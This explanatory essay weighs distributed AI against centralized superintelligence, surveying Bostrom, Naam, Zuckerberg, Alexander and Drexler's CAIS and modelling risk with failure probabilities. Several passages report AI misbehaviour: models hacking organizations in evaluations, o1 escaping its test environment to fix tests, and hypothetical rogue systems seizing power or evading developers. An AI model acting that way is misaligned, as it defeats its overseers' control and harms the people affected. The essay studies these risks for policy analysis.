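# Does distributing AI across society lower existential risk compared with centralized superintelligence?

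## The claim and the background needed to judge it

Researchers and technologists have argued for more than a decade about how widely advanced artificial intelligence should be distributed. Some think humanity is safer when many people and institutions have powerful AI and none is far more powerful than the rest. Others think AI may become too dangerous to spread, and that a few careful developers, or even one, should stay in charge of it. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field, is central to the argument.

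The first view appears in its plainest form in Open Source Ecology's *Civilization-Scale Intelligence Systems*, a wiki entry from a project that develops open-source industrial infrastructure. The alternative to one superintelligent entity, on this account, is a network of humans, AI assistants, institutions and open knowledge that together achieve more than any member could alone. Science and open-source software already work roughly this way. AI helps with design, analysis and coordination, and human communities set the direction. The entry lists four reasons why such a network "may significantly reduce" existential risk compared with centralized superintelligence:

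- many parties share the work of oversight
- people can see how the network reaches decisions
- people with different values negotiate over what it should do
- no single failure brings down the whole

The entry contains no evidence for any of these claims, so "may" is appropriate. For example, distributing AI does not by itself make decisions transparent, since a million private assistants could well be harder to inspect than one public system.

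Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would therefore count, even if everyone survived it. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, uses the term more narrowly. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he told Yascha Mounk that it means wiping out humanity, and he considered AI about as likely to do that as aliens are to land tomorrow. His definition leaves out much of the case against a single superintelligence, because its critics mostly fear tyranny. The wider definition includes both kinds of catastrophe, and a policy that makes one less likely may make the other more likely.

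### Singleton and Plural

In July 2026, Ramez Naam, a computer scientist, investor and science fiction writer, described two visions of a safe future. In the Singleton world, the most trustworthy people happen to be the first to build an ultra-powerful system, and everyone's safety depends on how well they designed it. In the Plural world, almost everyone has access to powerful AI from many sources, and safety comes from the resilience of decentralized systems and from checks and balances. Naam expects accidents, malicious use and unintended side effects in the Plural world. But it avoids concentrating power in one person, government or group, which he sees as the cause of some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He argues that more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments, so those who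 want to centralize AI bear the burden of proof.

In a later interview in *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) grouped AI with the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone rather than with nuclear weapons. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up in the United States hearing family stories about it. He read his interviewers a papal warning from 1501 that the Church must keep full control of the presses. He would like people to use AIs to check each other's AIs. He also thinks that having several competing developers of closed models is much safer than having one, and that open models would improve safety further.

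Closed and open models differ in who has access to the model's weights, which Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* describes as the billions of numerical settings that emerge from training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through a service the company controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model, and no one can recall it.

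When asked what evidence would change his preference, Naam named a world "where an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". This concession shows where he and his opponents disagree more clearly than his appeal to history does. No historical record can include human extinction, because nobody would have survived to write it, so the safety of past technologies is little evidence about the case his opponents have in mind. History does include many brutal tyrannies, so his argument is strong on that half of existential risk but rather weak on extinction.

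Naam also uses "Singleton" more narrowly than Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and effectively controls major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that nearly everyone follows and enforces on the rest. Bostrom adds that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals. So a world federation might let billions of people run their own AI while keeping final authority over a few matters, such as weapons. Centralized superintelligence is a narrower concept that covers only superintelligence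 existing as one system, or under one controlling body, with no rival of comparable power.

Both camps can find their best argument in Bostrom's short paper. In favour of a singleton, it could solve coordination problems that a crowd of independent powers may be unable to solve, arms races above all. Against it, "All the eggs are in one basket." When a single state goes bad, Bostrom points out, several things limit the damage:

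- rival states overtake it, or intervene
- some of its people leave
- technology and science filter in from abroad
- better-run societies elsewhere give reformers a model

A bad singleton would face no outside powers, so none of these would operate. It might also be permanent, if surveillance and other security technology let it stop every internal challenge. Bostrom nevertheless thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life would eventually form a singleton of some kind. If he is right, spreading AI widely today may have more effect on which singleton forms, and how, than on whether one forms.

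### Balance of power as a theory of safety

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the fullest case from inside the industry for distributing AI on 10 August 2026. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he calls balance of power "the foundation of safety". He argues that because people hold different values and would make different trade-offs on important issues, any single superintelligence would have to rank some values above others, and so could not be benevolent to everyone, however good the engineering. He says people and institutions with competing interests check one another, as they do under democratic government, and concludes that the safest course is to deliver superintelligence to everyone. For example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong on the merits, but if everybody had one, justice would be fairer than it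 is now. He extends the same reasoning to cybersecurity and, with more hesitation, to biology.

Zuckerberg also redefines alignment, which usually means getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. He thinks most laboratories treat it as a way to enforce one central set of values, and he wants it to mean that an agent shares the goals of the person it serves, within legal and safety limits. He reasons that people will not give sensitive tasks to an agent they distrust, so if billions of people come to use and scrutinize such agents, the industry will have solved alignment in this sense. He thinks the most dangerous scenario is one in which a laboratory trains a powerful model and keeps it for itself, because no other system could then check it.

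A single superintelligence could not please everyone, but that alone would not make it dangerous. Constitutional governments cannot please everyone either, and people live tolerably under many of them. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent singleton that stays almost invisible in daily life and only enforces certain background conditions, such as basic security. Such a system would have few value conflicts to settle. Whether anyone could build one and trust it to stay that limited is a separate, hard problem, but Zuckerberg's argument does not rule it out. In the lawyer example, two superintelligent lawyers produce a fair result because a court above them hears both sides and enforces a verdict, but rival states or rival AI systems may have no such authority above them.

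Casey Newton, a technology journalist, replied in his Platformer column *Superintelligence is a dragon*. He discloses at the start that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which competes with Meta. He worries most that Zuckerberg turns AI safety into a question of who holds power, when the prior question is whether anyone can control the systems. He cites recent cases in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI hacked people and organizations during routine cybersecurity evaluations. He finds it hard to conclude from these cases that developers should improve such models faster and give them to more people at once.

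Newton's other main objection is that trial and error can't fix some harms, such as an engineered pandemic. Zuckerberg proposes some safeguards against these, including controls on dangerous physical materials and quicker approval of new cures. But he would adjust the broader strategy once harmful examples begin to emerge, and the first example might itself be catastrophic.

Newton also shows how neatly the policy proposals fit Meta's business:

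- faster construction of data centres
- export controls on chips, which give Meta's open models an advantage over Chinese rivals
- fewer restrictions on training data, while writers and artists sue the company over it
- legal protection for distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one

Meta announced a new open model, Muse Glimmer, on the day the essay appeared (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Meta's commercial interest in open models does not make the essay's argument wrong. Companies that sell closed models also have commercial reasons to call open ones dangerous, and a reader should give less weight to both sides' claims.

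Matt Lane, of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, shares Zuckerberg's belief in openness but made a more useful criticism. He told Chan and Ortutay that open-source AI is important for protecting against AI-assisted hacking, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta had designed. A billion people using one company's agents would have wide access to AI but very little say over it. Zuckerberg partly acknowledges this problem, writing that no one person, including him, should decide how superintelligence is deployed. He also says Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for its releases.

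### Where the dispute came from

The same argument accompanied the founding of OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In the email, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he suggested a Manhattan Project for AI whose technology would belong to the world. OpenAI launched that December as a non-profit with $1 billion in commitments. OpenAI (2015) said that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

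The sentence originally ended "as is possible safely", as quoted in Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, and in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). OpenAI's own page no longer includes the word "safely".

The journalist Steven Levy asked Musk and Altman whether open technology would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and that together they contain the bad ones. He said many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way, whereas nothing could counteract a single dominant AI that went wrong or fell into the wrong hands. Naam and Zuckerberg made essentially the same argument eleven years later.

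The blogger Scott Alexander quoted that exchange six days after the announcement and attacked it in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). The post begins with a parable set in the 1920s, in which a group of elites fears that one nation will monopolize the atomic bomb. They discover a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T engine, though a small mistake in assembly destroys the hemisphere. They declare victory over monopoly and send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

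In the race the parable describes, Dr. Good will test an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral will not. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins if the two are otherwise evenly matched. The hope was that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and provide a lead. If Dr. Good publishes everything, that lead disappears, and the most careless person in the world sets the pace.

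Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan makes sense if AI improves slowly and people can control it, because there would then be many systems of similar ability and the main worry would be who controls them. Two things would undermine the plan. One is a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it in about a month, too fast for everyone to acquire an AI of their own. The other is the control problem, the difficulty of making a very capable AI do what people meant and of correcting it afterwards. If takeoff is hard and control is difficult, openness would give an untested superintelligence to whoever switches it on first.

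Events since then haven't fit either scenario very well. Zuckerberg describes an industry in which competitors copy innovations within months, which seems to fit the slow scenario. But the hacking incidents Newton cites suggest control is not easy, and a hard takeoff could still happen if AI systems start doing the research that improves them.

Alexander took extinction seriously but gave too little weight to concentrated power, the reverse of Naam's problem. He thought a government would break up any company that grew too strong, which doesn't help if the government is the monopolist. He also wrote that even a Google that ruled the world would not be comparable to the likely destruction of the human race. But the broader definition of existential risk includes permanent tyranny as well as extinction.

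Bill Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, defended open-source AI and wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale projects. Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that the AI safety community was divided, partly because many people feared that a small group would build a superintelligence and choose its values. Nick Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, judged that more openness would be mostly beneficial in the short term, with more complicated effects later. In a passage excerpted in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), he wrote that openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good, but that openness about source code and science could make the competition so close that the winner has no room for safety work.

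OpenAI moved towards Alexander's position. In an email about his article in January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, its research director, told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that keeping the science private was fine. Musk replied "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024), which published the exchange after Musk sued the company. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* raised a different objection, that OpenAI had set out to counter a dangerous leader but gave that leader a close competitor to race against.

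In July 2026, the two sides of this debate published rival letters. Twenty-five companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, released *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July, and more than 270 had signed it by 3 August. Employees of frontier AI companies organized the second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which was released four days after the first. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to slow the most advanced AI development, and more than 1,300 people signed it. Truthout argues that the two letters are more compatible than they look. Together they point to a world where AI is everywhere but a few companies still own the most powerful systems.

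In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Michael Dickens (2026) wants a pause in frontier development but also sees a possible benefit in distributing AI, so he doesn't fit neatly into either letter's camp. He thinks liberty survives today partly because power is fairly even, in that the most powerful person in the world has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful. Superintelligence could end that balance, and giving everyone a personal AI might preserve it. But he does not expect this to happen automatically, and he warns that the spread of AI also increases the catastrophic risks that come from competition.

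### What has to be true

Defenders of the claim need to show only that a world of many AIs is less dangerous than a world dominated by one superintelligence, not that it is safe. Their claim can hold even if one premise is somewhat weaker than they think, provided the danger of permanent tyranny is large enough to outweigh that weakness. Still, the arguments of Altman, Naam and Zuckerberg depend on six assumptions.

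1. Failures are independent, or people can recover from them. Having no single point of failure is worth little if all the systems share a flaw and fail together. It is worth nothing if one failure among thousands is enough to end everything, as with the Model T bomb.

2. AI systems check one another. Altman's many good AIs have to notice what a bad one is doing, have the means to stop it, and oppose it rather than join in.

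3. Defence keeps up with attack. Whatever wide access gives to people who want to do harm, it has to give at least as much to those who protect everyone else, and early enough to matter.

4. Racing stays bearable. More developers means more competition, and the pressure must not grow so strong that all of them behave like Dr. Amoral.

5. Power stays spread. An even start guarantees nothing about later years, and Zuckerberg himself concedes that a self-improving AI on a fraction of the world's computing power might come to outweigh everyone else combined.

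6. People keep control. Each person has to be able to direct the agent that acts in their name, and people together have to be able to direct the society those agents make up. An even balance among AI systems that no longer answer to anyone would protect the systems from each other, and nobody else.

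## What is being distributed, and compared with what

"Distributing AI" can mean spreading any of five things:

- frontier developers, the organizations that train models at or near the highest capability of the day
- access to their models, either through a service or as open weights
- control over the decisions inside a single project
- tasks, which many limited systems can share instead of one system doing everything
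- computing power, both for training models and for running them

A policy can spread one of these and leave the rest concentrated. For example, a developer with a billion users could still decide alone what its model refuses to do, what it costs and when it changes. Conversely, ten frontier developers could each keep their best model for their own staff. They could check one another, as Zuckerberg hopes, but the public would have no access to those models.

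Access also varies in strength. A company that offers a model as a service can watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model. It gives up these powers when it publishes the weights. Users can also get round an open-weight model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). Publishing weights does not add frontier developers, however. If ten thousand firms run copies of one model, every copy will have the flaws its developer left in it. Wide access does not guarantee careful testing either. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four standards for evaluating open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all four standards, and most met none.

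Control can be shared even when there is only one project. For example, a world laboratory could put each major decision to a vote of its member governments. By contrast, one person could run a company that publishes the weights of every model it makes.

Computing power is already spreading to some extent. Carnegie Mellon University expects part of it to move closer to users, from regional facilities to servers on an organization's premises and to individual devices. This could improve security, because organizations would send sensitive data outside less often. But if all those devices ran one company's model and installed its updates, that company would still control development. A dozen competing developers might also rent chips from the same cloud provider, which could then shut them all down.

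Tasks are the least obvious of the things that could be distributed. One company could divide them among ten thousand specialized systems in its own data centres, none capable of much alone, and share nothing with anyone. People have debated since 2019 whether this would be safer than one very capable system.

### Comprehensive AI Services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) challenged the assumption that superintelligence has to be an agent, a system that has goals and acts in the world to achieve them. Drexler proposed an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a growing collection of systems that each perform a limited task and that together can do everything a superintelligent agent could.

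Drexler's argument starts from what AI systems already do. A translation system takes in one text, produces another and stops. He calls this a service, a bounded task done with limited time and resources. The system could contain more knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry than any human has and still only translate. If its developers optimize it for both quality and efficiency, they penalize any computing it spends on something else.

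AI research also consists of tasks, such as devising training methods, searching for better network designs, building tests and designing chips, and none of these requires competence at everything. If AI can gradually automate human tasks in general, it can automate these too, and each improvement makes the next one faster. The result is recursive improvement without any single system having to rewrite itself, because specialized systems improve the methods that people and other systems use to build the next products.

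General intelligence comes from one service, the development of new services. When someone asks for something no existing system can do, one service interprets the request, and others ask for clarification, suggest designs, build and test a candidate, and monitor it in use. If this works for any task people might name, the collection is general although each part is limited. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do nearly every cognitive task people can. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a January 2019 workshop, Drexler (2019) wrote that "comprehensive" in CAIS serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

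The safety argument responds to Bostrom's warning that machines with very different final goals would have similar reasons to preserve themselves, gain resources and become more intelligent, since these help with almost any goal. Drexler replies that such reasons come from goals that extend indefinitely into the future. A service that finishes its job in an hour gains nothing from acquiring resources for next year, however intelligent it is. Developers can also test a fixed version thoroughly before release and make services compete with and criticize one another. He expects people to let AI make fast tactical decisions but keep strategic decisions for themselves, because speed matters less there and humans can evaluate the AI's advice.

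Drexler expects many services to be agents with narrow tasks, and he expects self-transforming agents to become easier to build as the technology improves. But he thinks people will have less reason to build self-transforming agents, because services will already do what such agents could do. If someone builds one anyway, he expects it to face security services that are already superintelligent. He also says CAIS carries ample risks. It could help bad actors or make dangerous agents easier to develop, and human organizations that use AI services may still seek power and resources for themselves.

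CAIS divides tasks among AI services but need not divide anything else, so one company could own every service. Drexler considers automated research compatible with both strong and weak centralization. He also notes that whoever can pool the experience of many deployed systems, such as self-driving cars that together cover millions of miles a day, may gain a decisive advantage in development. If Drexler is right, dividing tasks under a single owner would reduce the danger from misaligned AI but do nothing about the danger of tyranny.

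### Would agents win anyway?

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that AI systems limited to giving advice will lose to systems that act. His first reason is economic. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, speeding up the program can at most double the speed of the whole process. Customers also prefer results to advice; for example, they would rather arrive somewhere than receive directions.

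His second reason is that agents become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiments to try. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, began by predicting the moves in human games. It then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

This second argument weakens CAIS only slightly. Gwern and Drexler both cite research in which AI searches for better neural network designs. Gwern treats it as an example of agency because the system chooses what to try, while Drexler treats it as a service because the search is a limited task. Both descriptions are reasonable, since a system can make many choices within a limited task. The economic argument is harder to answer, because people have an economic incentive to keep loosening the limits on those tasks.

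The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the theory with Drexler over several months before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single superhuman system existed. But he thought a very powerful service would be hard to make safe even on its own, while weak services would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

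Ngo argued that many tasks do not divide neatly. Writing his comments, for example, required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he could not see how several services would share that understanding. It is also more efficient to put abilities that many tasks require in one system. A large project needs something to coordinate the services, and an overseer that assigns their work would need broad knowledge and might have to plan over long periods, so it would look a lot like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

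Ngo also expected pressure to remove humans. Once a chief executive cannot improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has no reason to keep one, and it might give the AI an unlimited goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than the other threats people had described.

Despite his criticisms, Ngo thought a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent. His main doubt was whether such a system would last, since he expected people to eventually build unified agents that would overtake it.

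As of 2026, Gwern's economic prediction looks right. AI laboratories sell agents because it makes business sense and users want them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book against building superintelligence. The supplement also reports that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This is awkward for Drexler because the model had a bounded task but went outside the bounds to finish it.

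Ngo's point about shared abilities has also held up fairly well. The leading models can write software, translate and draft contracts, so one general system often does what Drexler expected several specialized systems to do. Developers can still give such a model a narrow job, but its limits then come more from its instructions and permissions than from a lack of ability.

Drexler's account of AI research has done better. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that AI already automates significant parts of the work. Several frontier developers report that AI writes most of their new code, but no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. People still direct the research while AI does many of the tasks, much as Drexler described. But Ngo also expected services to come first, so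 the evidence so far cannot show which of them is right about what comes later.

### Is superintelligence already here?

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a talk covered by the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because each has capabilities that no individual has. He wants AI to extend these human relationships. He argues that when engineers separate digital systems from people, the systems become dangerous because they lack the feedback that would keep them stable, and less useful because they are not part of how people work.

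One of Weyl's examples is Kaizen, the Japanese manufacturing system. Factories gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, so they could improve their own steps without understanding the whole car. Another example is Polis, an online tool used in Taiwan that shows people where groups with different opinions agree. In both cases, somebody designed the flow of information well. Simply connecting more people can have the opposite effect, and Weyl blames social media for increasing polarization in the West.

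A corporation can design an aircraft that no single person could, but "superintelligence" usually refers only to AI. Corporations work at human speed, and their employees can refuse orders, resign or talk to the police. These limits make corporations and governments safer than a machine with the same abilities would be. If AI agents replaced most of a company's employees, it would keep its legal form but lose many of these limits, so past experience with corporations would be a poor guide to its safety.

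*Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier*, an October 2026 paper from RAND, an American research organization, argues that a distributed superintelligence already exists and is dangerous. Millions of models, agents and applications are spreading faster than any government can track. Machines can copy themselves cheaply, work quickly and remember a great deal, so even ordinary intelligence becomes powerful in a machine. As these systems multiply and coordinate, the paper claims, they achieve together what no single model can. It therefore calls for governance to cover open-weight models and agents as well as the leading laboratories.

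This is close to the network that Open Source Ecology recommends, except that nobody has designed it and nobody oversees it. RAND makes a good case that such a network can be dangerous, but its use of the word "superintelligence" is less convincing. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) finds that running more agents in parallel mostly adds speed, while the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly. He admits that there is less experimental evidence than he would like, and his doubts concern copies of today's models, not Drexler's varied services. Still, millions of agents can cause a lot of harm even if they can't solve problems that defeat the best humans.

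### Compared with what?

"Centralized superintelligence" also needs a definition, since its critics may have in mind control by one company, one state or an international body. Distribution also has two other alternatives, which are a handful of competing powers and a world that does not build superintelligence.

A single company raises the worry that its private owners would hold power over everyone else. RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* puts US companies first among those who could control AI development, and describes a government that lets them develop the technology without meaningful regulation. A company at least starts out under the authority of courts and a government, but whether it stays there depends on how powerful its AI becomes.

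A state has no such authority above it, and it already has an army and police. The commentary *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes strategists who warn that a country with sole possession of superintelligence "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the ...", and adds that they do not explain precisely how this would happen.

An international body that controlled a superintelligence could give many countries a vote or a veto. Control would be centralized in one institution, but its members might prevent any one country from taking it over. Nobody has built such a body for AI, so any comparison with it relies on guesses about how well it would work.

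A few rival powers might instead have systems of similar strength. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) examines such competition. Some writers would call this arrangement distribution because nobody has a monopoly, although nearly everyone on Earth would be outside the group that makes the decisions.

Finally, there might be no superintelligence, at least for some time. According to Ben Goertzel's *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Anthropic wants to preserve the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, with laboratories in several countries able to verify that the others have stopped, but concedes that comparable arms-control agreements took decades to build. Goertzel, who is developing a decentralized AI system called Hyperon, points out that verification depends on frontier AI needing large, identifiable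 computing facilities. If ordinary computers were enough, inspectors would have no obvious place to look. So spreading computing power could remove the option of a pause, even for people who later wanted one.

Distribution could be safer than some of these alternatives and more dangerous than others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of existential catastrophe was 10% with widely distributed superintelligence, 20% with superintelligence under one company, 7% under a well-run international body, and 3% if everyone stopped. Distribution would halve the risk compared with the company but more than triple it compared with stopping. An argument that distribution is safer than a corporate monopoly would be correct, but distribution would still be more dangerous than the other two options.

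The invented 3% also applies only if stopping is possible. If an attempted pause would only put a secret government project ahead, the relevant comparison is with that project.

### Before and after superintelligence

It also matters which period the claim is about. The development period includes the race to build superintelligence and the first attempts to control it. A more lasting state follows, in which some set of people or systems has the power that superintelligence provides. Goertzel treats the time between the first human-level AGI and robust superintelligence as a separate problem, and worries that poor countries could suffer badly during it even if the final result is good.

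AI can be centralized while superintelligence is being developed and distributed afterward, or the reverse. One careful developer could build superintelligence alone and then share control with everyone, which is roughly what Altman proposed to Musk in 2015. This would avoid a race, but the developer would have to give up power when nobody could force it to. Alternatively, dozens of developers could compete until one pulled far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

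Ngo similarly considered CAIS potentially a good model of the early steps towards AGI, but a worse one of the later period that worried him most. Evidence that AI services work safely today is therefore useful for judging the transition, but much weaker evidence about whether the arrangement could last.

### Two common mistakes

People often compare the best version of the arrangement they favor with the worst version of the other. Advocates of distribution compare well-informed citizens whose AIs check one another with a dictator who has a superintelligence. Advocates of centralization compare a cautious laboratory with a world in which every terrorist has the same model. Scott Alexander's parable of the Model T bomb partly does this, since in it the bomb is easy to build and impossible to defend against.

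Goertzel does better at first. He says that decentralization rules out some problems and allows others, and that choosing it over centralization does not by itself determine safety. But he then compares Hyperon, which has yet to reach AGI, with "an opaque corporate or military fortress" and an uncoordinated free-for-all of open weights. Inventors usually describe their own designs more favorably than institutions run by other people. It would be fairer to compare a version of Hyperon that has some careless or hostile participants with a laboratory run about as well as existing ones.

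The other mistake is to confuse wide use with wide control. A billion people can depend on a company's model without being able to stop the company from changing it. Open weights give users more control, because users can keep a version they like and alter it. But they still don't control the next model or what other people do with the same weights.

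## How the number of actors changes the risk

Adding more AI systems can raise or lower the risk, depending on how many have to fail before the harm is irreversible. In Scott Alexander's parable of the Model T bomb, one failure is enough. Sam Altman expected many good AIs to stop a bad one, so in his view a large share of them would have to fail together. Both arguments rest on simple probability theory that neither Alexander nor Altman spelled out.

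### Ten systems

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten AI systems each have a 10% chance of failing badly, for example by escaping their developers' control and trying to seize power. Suppose also that the failures are independent, so one system's failure doesn't change the probability of another's.

Suppose ten AI systems each have an independent 10% chance of failing, and a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. The chance that none fails is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% risk of catastrophe. For n systems that each fail with probability p, the risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

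If any one working system can stop all the others, a catastrophe happens only when all ten fail, so the risk is pⁿ, or one in ten billion here.

A catastrophe might also require at least k of the n systems to fail. If each fails independently with probability p, the chance of exactly i failures is C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i systems from n. The risk is the sum of these chances from i = k to i = n, which statisticians call a binomial tail. If p is 10% and a catastrophe takes five failures out of ten, the risk is about 0.16%, or roughly one in 600.

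If each system has an independent 10% chance of failing, relying on a single system carries a 10% risk. Ten systems are more than six times as dangerous as one if any failure is fatal, but about sixty times safer if it takes five failures. Two people who agree on the 10% could therefore still disagree about whether distribution lowers the risk, because they disagree about how many failures would be fatal.

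### A shared cause

Assuming independence is optimistic, since developers copy one another's methods and train on much of the same text. If half of each system's 10% risk instead comes from one shared cause, such as a flaw in training data that all ten used, there is a 5% chance that all ten fail at once. If that doesn't happen, each system still has a slightly over 5% chance of failing for its own reasons, which keeps its total risk at 10%.

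| Failures needed for a catastrophe | Risk if failures are independent | Risk if half comes from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 65% | 45% |
| At least five | 0.16% | 5% |
| All ten | One in ten billion | 5% |

When a catastrophe requires five failures, the shared flaw makes it about thirty times more likely. Adding more systems would not help. If c is the probability of the shared failure and q is each system's chance of failing by itself, the risk that all n systems fail is c + (1 − c)qⁿ. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but c stays at 5%.

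When one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the shared flaw lowers the risk from 65% to 45%, because failures that happen together leave more cases in which nothing fails. Diversity among AI systems therefore helps a lot if they are supposed to check one another, but raises the risk if any single failure would be fatal.

In spacecraft, failures with a shared cause limit how much redundancy improves reliability. Jones (2025) of NASA, in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, estimated that shared causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, and that going beyond two or three identical units usually adds little reliability. Harden (2017), in *How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy?*, considered a spacecraft computer that needs only one working data line, and assumed that each line has a one in 1,000 chance of failing. If failures were independent, two lines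 would both fail one time in a million. Using nuclear-industry data on shared failures, Harden instead estimated one in 14,300 for two lines and one in 233,200 for eight.

Harden's figures keep improving slowly as lines are added, because a fault that disables two lines may leave a third working. The AI example is more pessimistic because it assumes the shared flaw always affects all ten systems. A real flaw might affect six and leave four working. That would help greatly if one working system could stop the rest, but not if five failures were enough to cause disaster. Jones recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, and avoiding shared control, power or location.

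### Weakest links and best shots

The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied the same patterns in public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets. If each family on a low island builds its own stretch of sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch. With a best-shot good, only the best contribution counts. If a dozen laboratories look for a vaccine and one finds it, the other eleven labs' failures hardly matter. Safety from AI is a weakest-link good if any failure is fatal, and a best-shot good if one working system can stop the rest.

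The difference also affects how hard people try. In theory, people free ride, or leave the work to others, least with weakest-link goods and most with best-shot goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this in experiments. AI developers may therefore not police one another if one good defender would be enough, because each has a reason to leave the expensive monitoring to somebody else.

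People have more reason to contribute to a weakest-link good, such as a sea wall around an island, because nobody else can make up for the stretch they neglect. But this only motivates people who care whether the island floods. Suppose nine developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a tenth, careless one has a 50% chance. The total risk from the nine is about 9%, and the tenth raises it to about 54%.

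An engineered pandemic is mostly a weakest-link problem, because one group with the right skills and materials can start an outbreak whatever everyone else does. The response is closer to a best-shot good, because one effective vaccine can protect the whole world. If ten groups each had a 10% chance of releasing a pathogen, the chance of at least one release would be 65%. If the world contained nine in ten outbreaks, each group's chance of causing an uncontained outbreak would be 1%, and the total risk would fall to just under 10%.

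A rogue AI could fit either pattern. If ten systems have similar abilities and one misbehaves, the other nine might contain it, so a catastrophe would take several failures. If one system could do irreversible damage before the others detected it, a single failure would be enough. Which formula applies therefore depends partly on how far ahead the strongest system is, and could change within months even if p did not.

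Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If an army of AI systems all obeyed one commander, that person could carry out a coup alone. Spreading control of those systems among several people would restore some of the old protection, but it would also put more people in a position to attempt a coup.

### Attempts that fail

Even if one success is fatal, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ may exaggerate the danger. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues call this model naive in *Safety Cases* (2024), because an AI system may attempt a catastrophe and fail, and its developer can then respond. They consider an extreme policy in which the developer withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches a competent attempt. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If the attempts are independent, the probability of catastrophe is P(succeeds)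 / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)].

For example, suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, a 60% chance of alerting the developer and a 30% chance of failing unnoticed. The risk is then 10 divided by 70, or about 14%, however many attempts the systems make. If nobody responded to the failures, ten attempts would carry a 65% risk.

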